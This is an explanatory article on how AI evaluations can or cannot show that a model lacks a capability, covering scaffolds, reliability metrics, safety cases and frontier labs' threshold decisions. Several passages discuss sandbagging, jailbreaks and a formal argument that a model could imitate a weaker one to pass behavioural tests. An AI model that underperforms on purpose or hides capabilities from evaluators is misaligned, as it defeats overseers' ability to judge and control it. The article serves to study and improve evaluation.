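# Using Evaluations to Show That an AI Model Lacks a Required Capability

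## What it means for a model to lack a required capability

An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an AI system tasks and scores the results by fixed rules. Developers run evaluations to compare models and to find out whether one is good enough for a particular job. A bank may want to know whether a model can answer customers while following the bank's conduct rules, and a shop may want to know whether a model can handle refunds. If the model passes, the developer has at least seen it do the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model, its instructions, the software around it or the test.

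An inability finding is the conclusion that a model, under stated conditions, does not reach the required level, which is the lowest success rate on a stated set of tasks that is acceptable for the intended use. Companies use such findings to decide whether to go ahead with a product. They also use them for some safety decisions, such as releasing a model because tests suggest that it cannot carry out a dangerous task. Developers and researchers disagree about how much a failed test can prove. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about the word "can't", which people use for claims that need quite different evidence.

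### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the parts of such a test. A task is one test problem, with set inputs and a rule for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the attempt. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message and tool call. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

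Two kinds of software surround the model during a test. The evaluation harness runs the tasks, records the attempts and applies the graders. The scaffold is part of the system under test. It gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, so that the model can act as an agent instead of only producing text. Many papers call the scaffold an "agent harness" or just a "harness", which makes the two easy to confuse.

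### Why a score belongs to a model and its setup

Nobody can test a language model on its own. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes such a model as, at its core, a function that takes a list of word fragments and scores each possible next fragment. Even a simple question-and-answer test needs a way of wording the question and a rule for using those scores to choose a fragment. An agent needs much more. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) ties each success probability to a particular grader and a fixed configuration of model, scaffold and environment.

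The difference can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model was incapable of a third of the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had already tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

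Scaffolds have smaller effects in customer service, but these can still change decisions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 banking-conduct cases. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. A bank that required 90% would have accepted the model in the first scaffold and rejected it in the second. For another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold had no significant effect.

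Researchers disagree about how general this is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a shared public evaluation) of programming tasks, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under a common scaffold, while changing only the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%. Liu and Han (2026) object in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most such comparisons rest on single runs, and that scores also change when testers rerun the same setup. They tested seven models in three production scaffolds and added the missing reruns. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds and rerunning an unchanged setup each changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks.

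That is a good reason to distrust small differences between mature scaffolds, but it is less reassuring to a developer whose own pairing of model and scaffold is an exception. Liu and Han found exceptions, including a loss of 8 to 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B under a scaffold that did not continue replies cut off at the output limit. A developer assessing one product needs the score for its model and scaffold together, reported with the setup.

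### Three things that "the model can't do it" may mean

An engineer who reports that a model can't do a job may mean that no setup would make the model succeed, that it does not succeed under the setup the product will use, or that it succeeds under that setup but less often than the job requires.

The claim about every setup is by far the strongest. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use a simple idea of ability, in which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. Saying that a model lacks the ability then means that no such conditions exist. In their example, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries gets one wrong in a badly lit room but still has the ability. Similarly, a model that fails under a clumsy prompt may still be able to do the task. They also hold that only outputs aimed at the task should count, so a trial in which the model was in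 effect doing something else is not evidence of inability.

Evidence for such a broad claim has to come from elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance observed in a test and what better elicitation would obtain, and to claim that no setup would work is to claim that this gap is too small to matter. Even a hundred failed setups support the claim without proving it, because one setup that works reliably would refute it. Harding and Sharadin's procedure tries several sets of conditions and declares the model unable if none succeeds. That is a sensible place to stop, but conditions that weren't tried might still succeed. They also identify a model by its parameters, the numbers that training sets, so on their definition fine-tuning (further training of an existing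 model on examples of a task) produces a different model. If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether "the model" could do the task.

The claim about the product's own setup requires much less evidence. The developer keeps the test conditions fixed to match those customers will encounter, chooses tasks that resemble real cases, and runs each task several times. If nearly all the trials fail on tasks known to be solvable, the claim holds for that setup. Public benchmark scores can't replace these trials. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) distinguishes the "frontier evals" OpenAI uses to measure its models across domains from the "contextual evals" a business builds around its own workflow, and recommends a test environment that closely mirrors real conditions.

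To show that a model succeeds too rarely, a developer needs to measure its success rate over enough tasks and trials to say with some confidence that the rate is below the required level. That level has to be set before the run, because without a figure to compare against, the judgment that the model succeeds too rarely is only an impression. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, puts the success criterion first and gives sample thresholds, such as users rating at least 70% of answers positively for a system that answers questions about documents.

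An average score alone can hide which of these situations a developer is in. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a made-up model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At first, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. In one kind of decline, it solves six tasks on every attempt and four on none, so it has lost three tasks outright but is as reliable as before on the other six. In another, it still solves the original nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four. It has not lost the ability to do any of them, but a customer could no longer rely on it for any.

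Product decisions usually depend on whether the model works often enough in the planned setup, not whether it could succeed with a scaffold the team will never build. The broader claim, that the model would also fail in other setups, matters when a team must decide whether further work on the setup is worth the money, and in safety cases, where a malicious user may choose the setup.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

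Two measures separate occasional from consistent success. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, its chance of at least one success in three independent trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding in all three is 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten trials, the chance of at least one success rises to almost 100%, while the chance of succeeding every time falls below 6%.

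This calculation holds for a single task but not for the average of a suite, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. An agent that always solves three-quarters of its tasks and never solves the others also averages 75%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75% because repetition changes nothing. Testers therefore calculate the measure for each task and then average the results. From n trials with c successes, they estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed 75% gives 42%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overstates consistency on average.

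Real agents show both patterns at once. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, its pass@3 was 54.2% and its pass^3 was 31.2%, so it solved 15 tasks all three times, 11 once or twice, and 22 never. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero. More attempts might help with the 11 tasks it solved inconsistently. The results give no sign that more attempts would help with the 18, though repeated failure does not prove that the chance of success is zero.

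The right measure for a product depends on whether anything can pick out the good attempt. A coding tool can write several versions of a program, run the tests and discard the versions that fail, so pass@k describes it fairly if the extra attempts are affordable. A customer who requests a refund gets only one answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for this kind of work, using simulated customers who wanted to return goods or change flights. The model gpt-4o, long since superseded, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Even an agent that handles one kind of request correctly 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

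### Scores that should start low and scores that should stay high

Testers sometimes want a low score. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what an agent can do well, from regression evaluations, which check whether it still does what it used to do. A capability evaluation should start with a low pass rate, because it uses tasks the agent struggles with and gives the team room to improve. The pass rate on a regression evaluation should stay near 100%. Once an agent consistently passes the tasks in a capability evaluation, the team can move them into the regression suite and run them after every change.

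The same 62% therefore calls for different responses. On a new capability evaluation, it is a first score, and we don't yet know whether the model can do better. On a regression evaluation, it is a sign that something has gone wrong. The agent passed those tests before, so a missing capability is a less likely cause than a change to the prompt, the tools or the model version.

### A refund agent that passes 31 of 50 cases

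An invented example illustrates these distinctions. An online shop wants an agent to settle refund requests. The agent consists of a model, a prompt that contains the refund policy, and a scaffold with tools for looking up orders, checking a customer's identity and issuing refunds. The shop decides that the agent must resolve 95% of cases correctly. Its developers write 50 tasks from old support tickets; Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 for a first suite. A second model plays the customer. One grader checks whether the right refund appears in the shop's database. Another reads the transcript, because the database can end up correct even if the agent never asked the customer to confirm, as Yao and colleagues note of their own scoring.

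On the first run, with one trial per task, the agent passes 31 tasks and fails 19. That is 62%, and the required level on this suite means 48 passes. Someone on the team says that the model can't do refunds. The run supports nothing so general. It covers a single setup, and one trial per task cannot separate the cases that the agent never solves from those it solves every other time. Each of the 19 failures could have any of several causes:

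- The test may be faulty. A grader might reject a correct refund because it expects the postage to be included, or the task might omit a fact on which the answer depends. The developers have no reference solutions yet, that is, known answers that pass every grader and so prove that the tasks have a solution.
- The prompt may be poor. If a failure disappears when the same model gets better instructions or context, it was a prompting failure.
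- The agent may lack a tool. It cannot apply a 30-day limit if it has no way to see when the parcel arrived.
- The computing budget, meaning the text, steps or time that the model may use on one attempt, may be too small for a customer with four orders and two complaints.
- The model may be withholding effort. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging.
- The model may have a real limit, so that none of these repairs would make it handle the case reliably.

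The 19 failures may have different causes, and one failure may have two. But even if real limits account for only three of them, fixing every other cause would bring the agent to 47 passes out of 50, or 94%. That is still below the required level, so the shop would still have to say no.

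## The view that a well-made evaluation can show inability

Many developers and safety researchers treat the six possible causes of the 19 failures as a list of things to check, rather than a reason never to trust a failed test. Once a team has worked through the list, they regard the remaining failures as good enough evidence to act on, without requiring proof. A shop that wrongly concludes that its agent can't settle refunds loses a product it could have had, and it can decide beforehand how much risk of that mistake to accept.

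AI companies have used the same reasoning to justify releasing models. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, they relied for about two years on their models' low scores in tests of dangerous abilities. They argued, for example, that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

A safety case sets out such reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases for AI, traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in such industries keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

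Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could use to show that an AI system is safe into four kinds. They compared the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who couldn't steal it under any circumstances. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber doesn't steal, and in a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety. They thought that tests of dangerous capabilities could support a strong inability argument with existing methods, but only for fairly weak systems. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

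### From a danger to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the inability argument in full for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that releasing a system creates no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can test directly. They then replace it, step by step, with more specific claims until they reach one that a test score can support. Each replacement needs its own justification. For example, failing a set of exercises is evidence that a system lacks hacking ability only if the exercises resemble real hacking.

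The argument begins with a risk model, which names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In Goemans and colleagues' main example, a person without technical expertise uses the system to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The danger threshold is the point at which the system would raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues would have developers test at least the risk models that demand the least skill, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder attacks.

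This covers only familiar kinds of attack. For kinds nobody has seen yet, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline. Taking the system offline doesn't work if the model's parameters are public, because other people can keep copies.

The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable stand-ins for the dangerous activity. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. In an inability argument, any system with the dangerous capability must be able to do the proxy task. Failing the task then implies that the model lacks the capability, but a model that passes may still lack it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that might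 support itself financially and copy itself across the internet. Their proxy task is to open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs, because a model that can't do that won't be able to do the rest.

The developer also has to know what a score means. Ideally, people at each skill level attempt the same tasks using only internet search, and their scores show where the threshold lies. Such experiments are imperfect because volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a company eager to release its model has a reason to pick tasks that the model fails, and they suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

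The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. The model may work alone, work with hints from a tester, or help human volunteers through a chat window. One setting is rarely enough, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than a person typing questions. The result in each setting must fall below the threshold, and independent reviewers can look for mistakes in how the developer ran or interpreted the tests.

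The last part of the argument is that elicitation was adequate. Goemans and colleagues consider the possibility that the testers did not try hard enough or that the model was sandbagging. How hard testers must try depends on the attacker. A novice will write simple prompts, but a well-funded group may add tools, build a scaffold and fine-tune the model. At the most demanding standard, testers do all of this and revise their setup on separate practice tasks until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. Fine-tuning also provides some evidence against sandbagging, although it can fail to bring out an ability the model has.

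Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters" throughout, reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, a government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than anything the testers have. They also leave some claims as assumptions, including that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important ways for elicitation to fail. They treat every claim as either true or false, though they suggest that later versions attach probabilities. This would matter because if each of an argument's five steps had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be about 77%. If a step failed, the argument would no longer establish its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

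### The same argument for the refund agent

The shop can build its case in the same order, replacing the danger threshold with the required 95% and the risk model with a description of the job. The easiest cases have one order, one complaint and a rule that clearly applies. If the agent falls well short of 95% even on these, the shop has little reason to expect 95% on the full mixture.

The shop's proxy tasks are the 50 cases from old support tickets. These are much closer to the real job than a capture-the-flag challenge is to an attack on a power grid, because the shop can safely test the job itself on a copy of its database. The shop still has to show that old tickets resemble current ones. Its support staff can provide the human comparison. If they settle 49 of the 50 cases correctly, 95% is a realistic requirement. If experienced staff settle only 44, the shop should recheck the graders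 or the required level before it attributes a low score to the agent.

The evaluation setting is the setup of the planned product. A shop that is also considering an assistant for its staff needs a second setting, in which an employee can correct the agent before it issues the refund. Someone other than the agent's developers should read a sample of the transcripts. (How many trials the shop needs is a separate statistical question.)

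To elicit the model's best performance, the developers would revise the prompt, add missing tools and raise the computing budget, using a separate set of tickets for practice. They could stop when further changes no longer helped and they knew of nothing else likely to make a large difference. Their report would list what they tried, so that a colleague with another idea could check whether they had already tried it.

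The shop's claim is easier to support than the one about cyberattacks, because no outsider will choose the setup. Clymer and colleagues require a safety team's red team, which plays the attackers, to be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, and they admit this is hard to show. At the shop, the people who test the agent would also build any better setup. A mistake would also be less serious. If a safety team wrongly concludes that a model lacks a capability, the company may release a dangerous model, whereas the shop would keep paying people to handle refunds.

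### Safety margins

Even careful testers will miss some prompts and scaffolds. The usual answer is a safety margin, a gap between the result and the threshold wide enough to allow for what they missed. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It is so far from being dangerous that no likely improvement in scaffolds would change the verdict, so testers can reach that verdict without trying every prompt.

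One way to obtain a margin is to test tasks that are easier than the real one. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's published report on the model's testing and safeguards, describes such a test. OpenAI built a practice network resembling that of a small online retailer and asked its models to steal sensitive data from it. It ran 30 trials in each of three conditions: with only the goal, with a rough plan of attack, and with part of the code for the attack. No model succeeded with only the goal or with the plan, even when one success in 12 attempts was enough. ChatGPT agent and two older models succeeded with the partial code. Failure with a plan is better evidence of inability than failure without one, because a slightly better prompt would probably not have led to success. OpenAI still warned that such results are likely to be lower bounds on what a model can do.

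Testers can also gain a margin by being better equipped than the users they have in mind. If specialists with custom tools and a model trained not to refuse can't get a dangerous result, a novice with the public version probably can't either. This works less well against governments, which may have better data and more staff than the testers. For such cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend a threshold low enough that a model could improve somewhat after release and still not be dangerous.

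Finally, the score may be far below the threshold. Suppose that after all its repairs the refund agent passes 33 of the 50 cases, when the required level is 48. One faulty grader and a few clumsy instructions could not account for the 15 missing passes, but they could easily account for two if the agent passed 46. With a score of 46, the shop could still say that this version wasn't good enough to launch, but it would have a weak case that no reasonable amount of further work would get the agent to 48.

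Measuring a margin is harder in practice. Anthropic's early safety policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin based on how much a model might grow. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

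Supporters of inability arguments accept that these arguments weaken as a model's margin below the threshold shrinks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* endorses the method for systems with "low enough capabilities". The institute writes that "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease" as results approach the threshold. It then matters more whether the tasks represent the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. The institute would then add other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.

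### Two companies stop relying on inability

In May 2025, concern about biological weapons led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. The standard is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and it said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below it.

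The wording reflects where Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that the stricter standard applies both to a model that reaches the threshold and to one that the company hasn't yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had shown that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below, but Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic still made some findings of inability, judging that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold and that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4 standard.

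OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, rather than that it was unable to rule this out. OpenAI defined this ability as "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. It applied the High safeguards anyway, reasoning that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it. The GPT-5 system card has the same wording about the lack of definitive evidence.

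The test results supported neither conclusion firmly. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40% on questions about problems in virology experiments. Every model also scored above 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, which only about a fifth of the PhD-level experts did, but none reached the experts' combined score of 80%. All of them did worse than the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. An argument for inability depends on a model failing tasks that any capable assistant could do, and these models passed many of them. That removed most of the evidence that they couldn't help a novice make a weapon, though it didn't show that they could.

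ChatGPT agent's cyber results, by contrast, were about the same as those of an older model, and OpenAI still placed the agent below High. But in March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that because of test results and expert assessments for its forthcoming model Astra, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is the next level above High.

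On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In this case, at least, "cannot rule out" was an early warning of a capability the model had.

The earlier findings of inability may still have been correct. The models changed, and the companies withdrew the claim when the margin became too small, much as the AI Security Institute had advised. But the method is limited because its results are clearest for models far from the threshold, while developers often most need an answer about a model close to it.

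### What developers still ruled out in 2026

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic continues to rule out some capabilities, on several grounds. The simplest is comparison with a stronger model. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument depends on the verdict on Mythos 5. If the tests missed something in both models, the comparison would not reveal it.

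Anthropic compares its strongest models with its own staff. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that the model had not accelerated research enough to cross the threshold. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. In its February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the company had already acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold then in force was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore began publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, instead of relying only on the claim that they were below the threshold.

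The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the most recent of these exclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In April, Anthropic had clarified that its threshold meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which may not be the same as a doubling of the pace of research inside one company. If it is the same, METR's central estimate is just below the threshold and its upper estimate is well above it, which leaves no safety margin.

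Anthropic no longer tries to show that its strongest models are unable to help with known biological or chemical weapons, a danger level it calls CB-1. It treats them as having this ability and claims only that they fall short of CB-2, the higher level, which concerns new weapons. It has also become less certain of this claim. In June, it called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

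The evidence now comes largely from exercises in which experts work with the model, because automated tests have not kept up. MCNAIR noted this dependence in its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May.

The November exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows how mixed such evidence can be. In the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the allowed 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls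 short of CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. The refund shop can answer that question about its own test because it set the required level at 48 passes before it began. Without such a figure, an outsider can't tell how far a model is below the required level.

Some broader safety arguments also still rely partly on inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. The first of its eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", while others concern the models' aims and the measures that would limit any harm. The first limitation it lists is that these covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

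## The view that failure shows only what the test drew out

Some critics think Anthropic's admission that its models might have abilities it hasn't found applies to every model and every test. They hold that an evaluation can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and budgets the testers tried, and someone else may soon get a better result.

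Many safety researchers now accept this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". It adds that the worst behavior testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

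### One success against many failures

Suppose the refund shop gives up when its agent passes 33 of the 50 cases, and a new employee then gets the same model to pass 48 by splitting each request into two steps. That one setup refutes the claim that none would work. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, because nobody can test prompts and tools that don't exist yet. A single pass on one task, though, shows only that the model can succeed once, and even that may be wrong if the model guessed or the grader accepted a bad answer. Showing that a setup reaches 95% takes as much careful measurement as showing that it doesn't. But developers can stop looking once they find such a setup, and until then they can always be told to look further.

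The best-known statement of the idea comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who began experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in June 2020. A heading in Gwern's notes reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means generating text from the model. Gwern was complaining about people who tried one prompt, got nonsense and announced that GPT-3 couldn't do the task. Gwern wrote that what mattered was "whether any prompt works". Other users soon repeated the heading as a reminder, as in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020).

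Gwern gave good examples of GPT-3 failing a test and then doing better when tested differently. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and better prompts later raised its score above 70%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 would supposedly fail, but they used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that altered the model and its settings. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

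The other half of the failures remained under the better setup, and Gwern did not claim that such failures mean nothing. Gwern's rule was to check four common causes first: too little room for context, a poor prompt, the way the model splits text into fragments, and randomness in choosing the output. Gwern would consider that language models might be unable to solve a problem only after excluding these. This rule is close to what defenders of inability findings recommend, which is to check causes one by one. In a test of parity (whether a count is odd or even), GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability however many examples Gwern added, and Gwern concluded that it showed no sign of learning from them.

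### Apollo's "evals gap"

By 2024, safety decisions depended on such tests, and the same worry had become a problem for policy. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers and governments, warned that rigorous statements about safety could require more and better evaluations than existed. Some tests that safety policies relied on did not exist yet. Others covered only a few of the ways harm might occur, so Apollo regarded them as spot checks.

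Apollo wrote that evaluators had no principled way to measure "how hard we tried" to draw out a model's capabilities, and could not set an upper bound on those capabilities by testing. It compared this to the problem of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers look for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that they are hard to find, yet users nearly always find one within hours or days. A few evaluators with limited time have the same difficulty predicting what the public will get a model to do.

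Apollo's term covers more than the elicitation gap, although *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of outdated claims in academic papers, uses the term more narrowly, for the observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with them. Apollo also thought that more money, people and time could close the gap. Others doubt that elicitation can ever be complete. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop. It suggests matching the effort that a motivated attacker would make, which gives testers a practical limit but doesn't show what the model could do with more effort.

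### Does failing a test mean that a model can't do harm?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the fullest version of the objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They identify two premises on which safety cases often depend. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that weaker "precursor" capabilities will appear before dangerous ones and give developers time to act.

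Their main evidence against the premise about failed tests is GPT-4 Turbo's record on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. At first the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Anyone who had cleared the model based on the original score would have greatly underestimated its ability.

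This is strong evidence against relying on a benchmark's early scores, but weaker evidence against a careful inability finding. Under the approach Goemans and colleagues propose, testers would have kept improving the scaffold until further work brought little gain. Barnett and Thiergart reply that testers have no principled way to recognize that point. Gains may stop because the model has reached its limit or because the testers have run out of ideas.

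They also point out that a model can learn from material in its prompt. A model that can do only some parts of a dangerous task may learn the rest from what a user supplies, and one that narrowly fails at every part may improve enough to succeed. Low scores on the separate parts therefore don't show that the model can't do the whole task.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledged that later models might need less help from scaffolds, which would make their abilities easier to find. So far, the evidence for this is poor. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 still differed by 37 points between two scaffolds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found in *More compute, more capability* that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger computing budget.

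How much a missed ability matters depends on who might use it. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse, testers don't have to find everything a model could do. Testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out its abilities, an advantage they lose if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 were missing important threats. A model acting on its own aims is a harder case, because it might use its abilities better than any human tester could, and it might deliberately underperform in tests.

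*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal argument about what a tester can learn from a model that may be hiding something. Color vision offers an analogy. Suppose a tester who can't tell navy from black asks people to sort pieces of cloth. Someone who sees the difference can put both colors in one pile without the tester noticing. But a person who confuses red with green can't hide it, because they will treat the two alike as soon as the tester presents both.

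Mahran proves a general version of this. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and knows how the evaluator perceives things, can pass for the evaluator's equal even if it draws many more. A model that draws fewer will fail once the evaluator has tried the inputs that the model confuses. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can tell apart, but not a maximum, and no test of behavior can expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model, even with more prompting. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behavior alone has to assume that the model is cooperating.

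The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. It also assumes that the model can work out the imitation. So it shows that perfect concealment would leave no trace in behavior, but not that any existing model can achieve it. A shop with a refund agent has much less reason to worry about concealment than a company testing for weapons knowledge, though the shop can't rule it out by testing alone.

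### Do warning signs come first?

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the premise about warning signs could fail. The dangerous capability might follow its precursor so quickly that it appears before the next round of tests. Or the two might appear together, perhaps because one improvement in training or elicitation produced both. Testers also have to find the precursor, so poor elicitation can delay the warning.

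Models' cyberattack capabilities are a useful test case because evaluators have tracked them for several years, and the expected order has broadly held. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models progressing from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability six months before it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

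The timing was much harder to predict. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it, and tracks the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then surpassed its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

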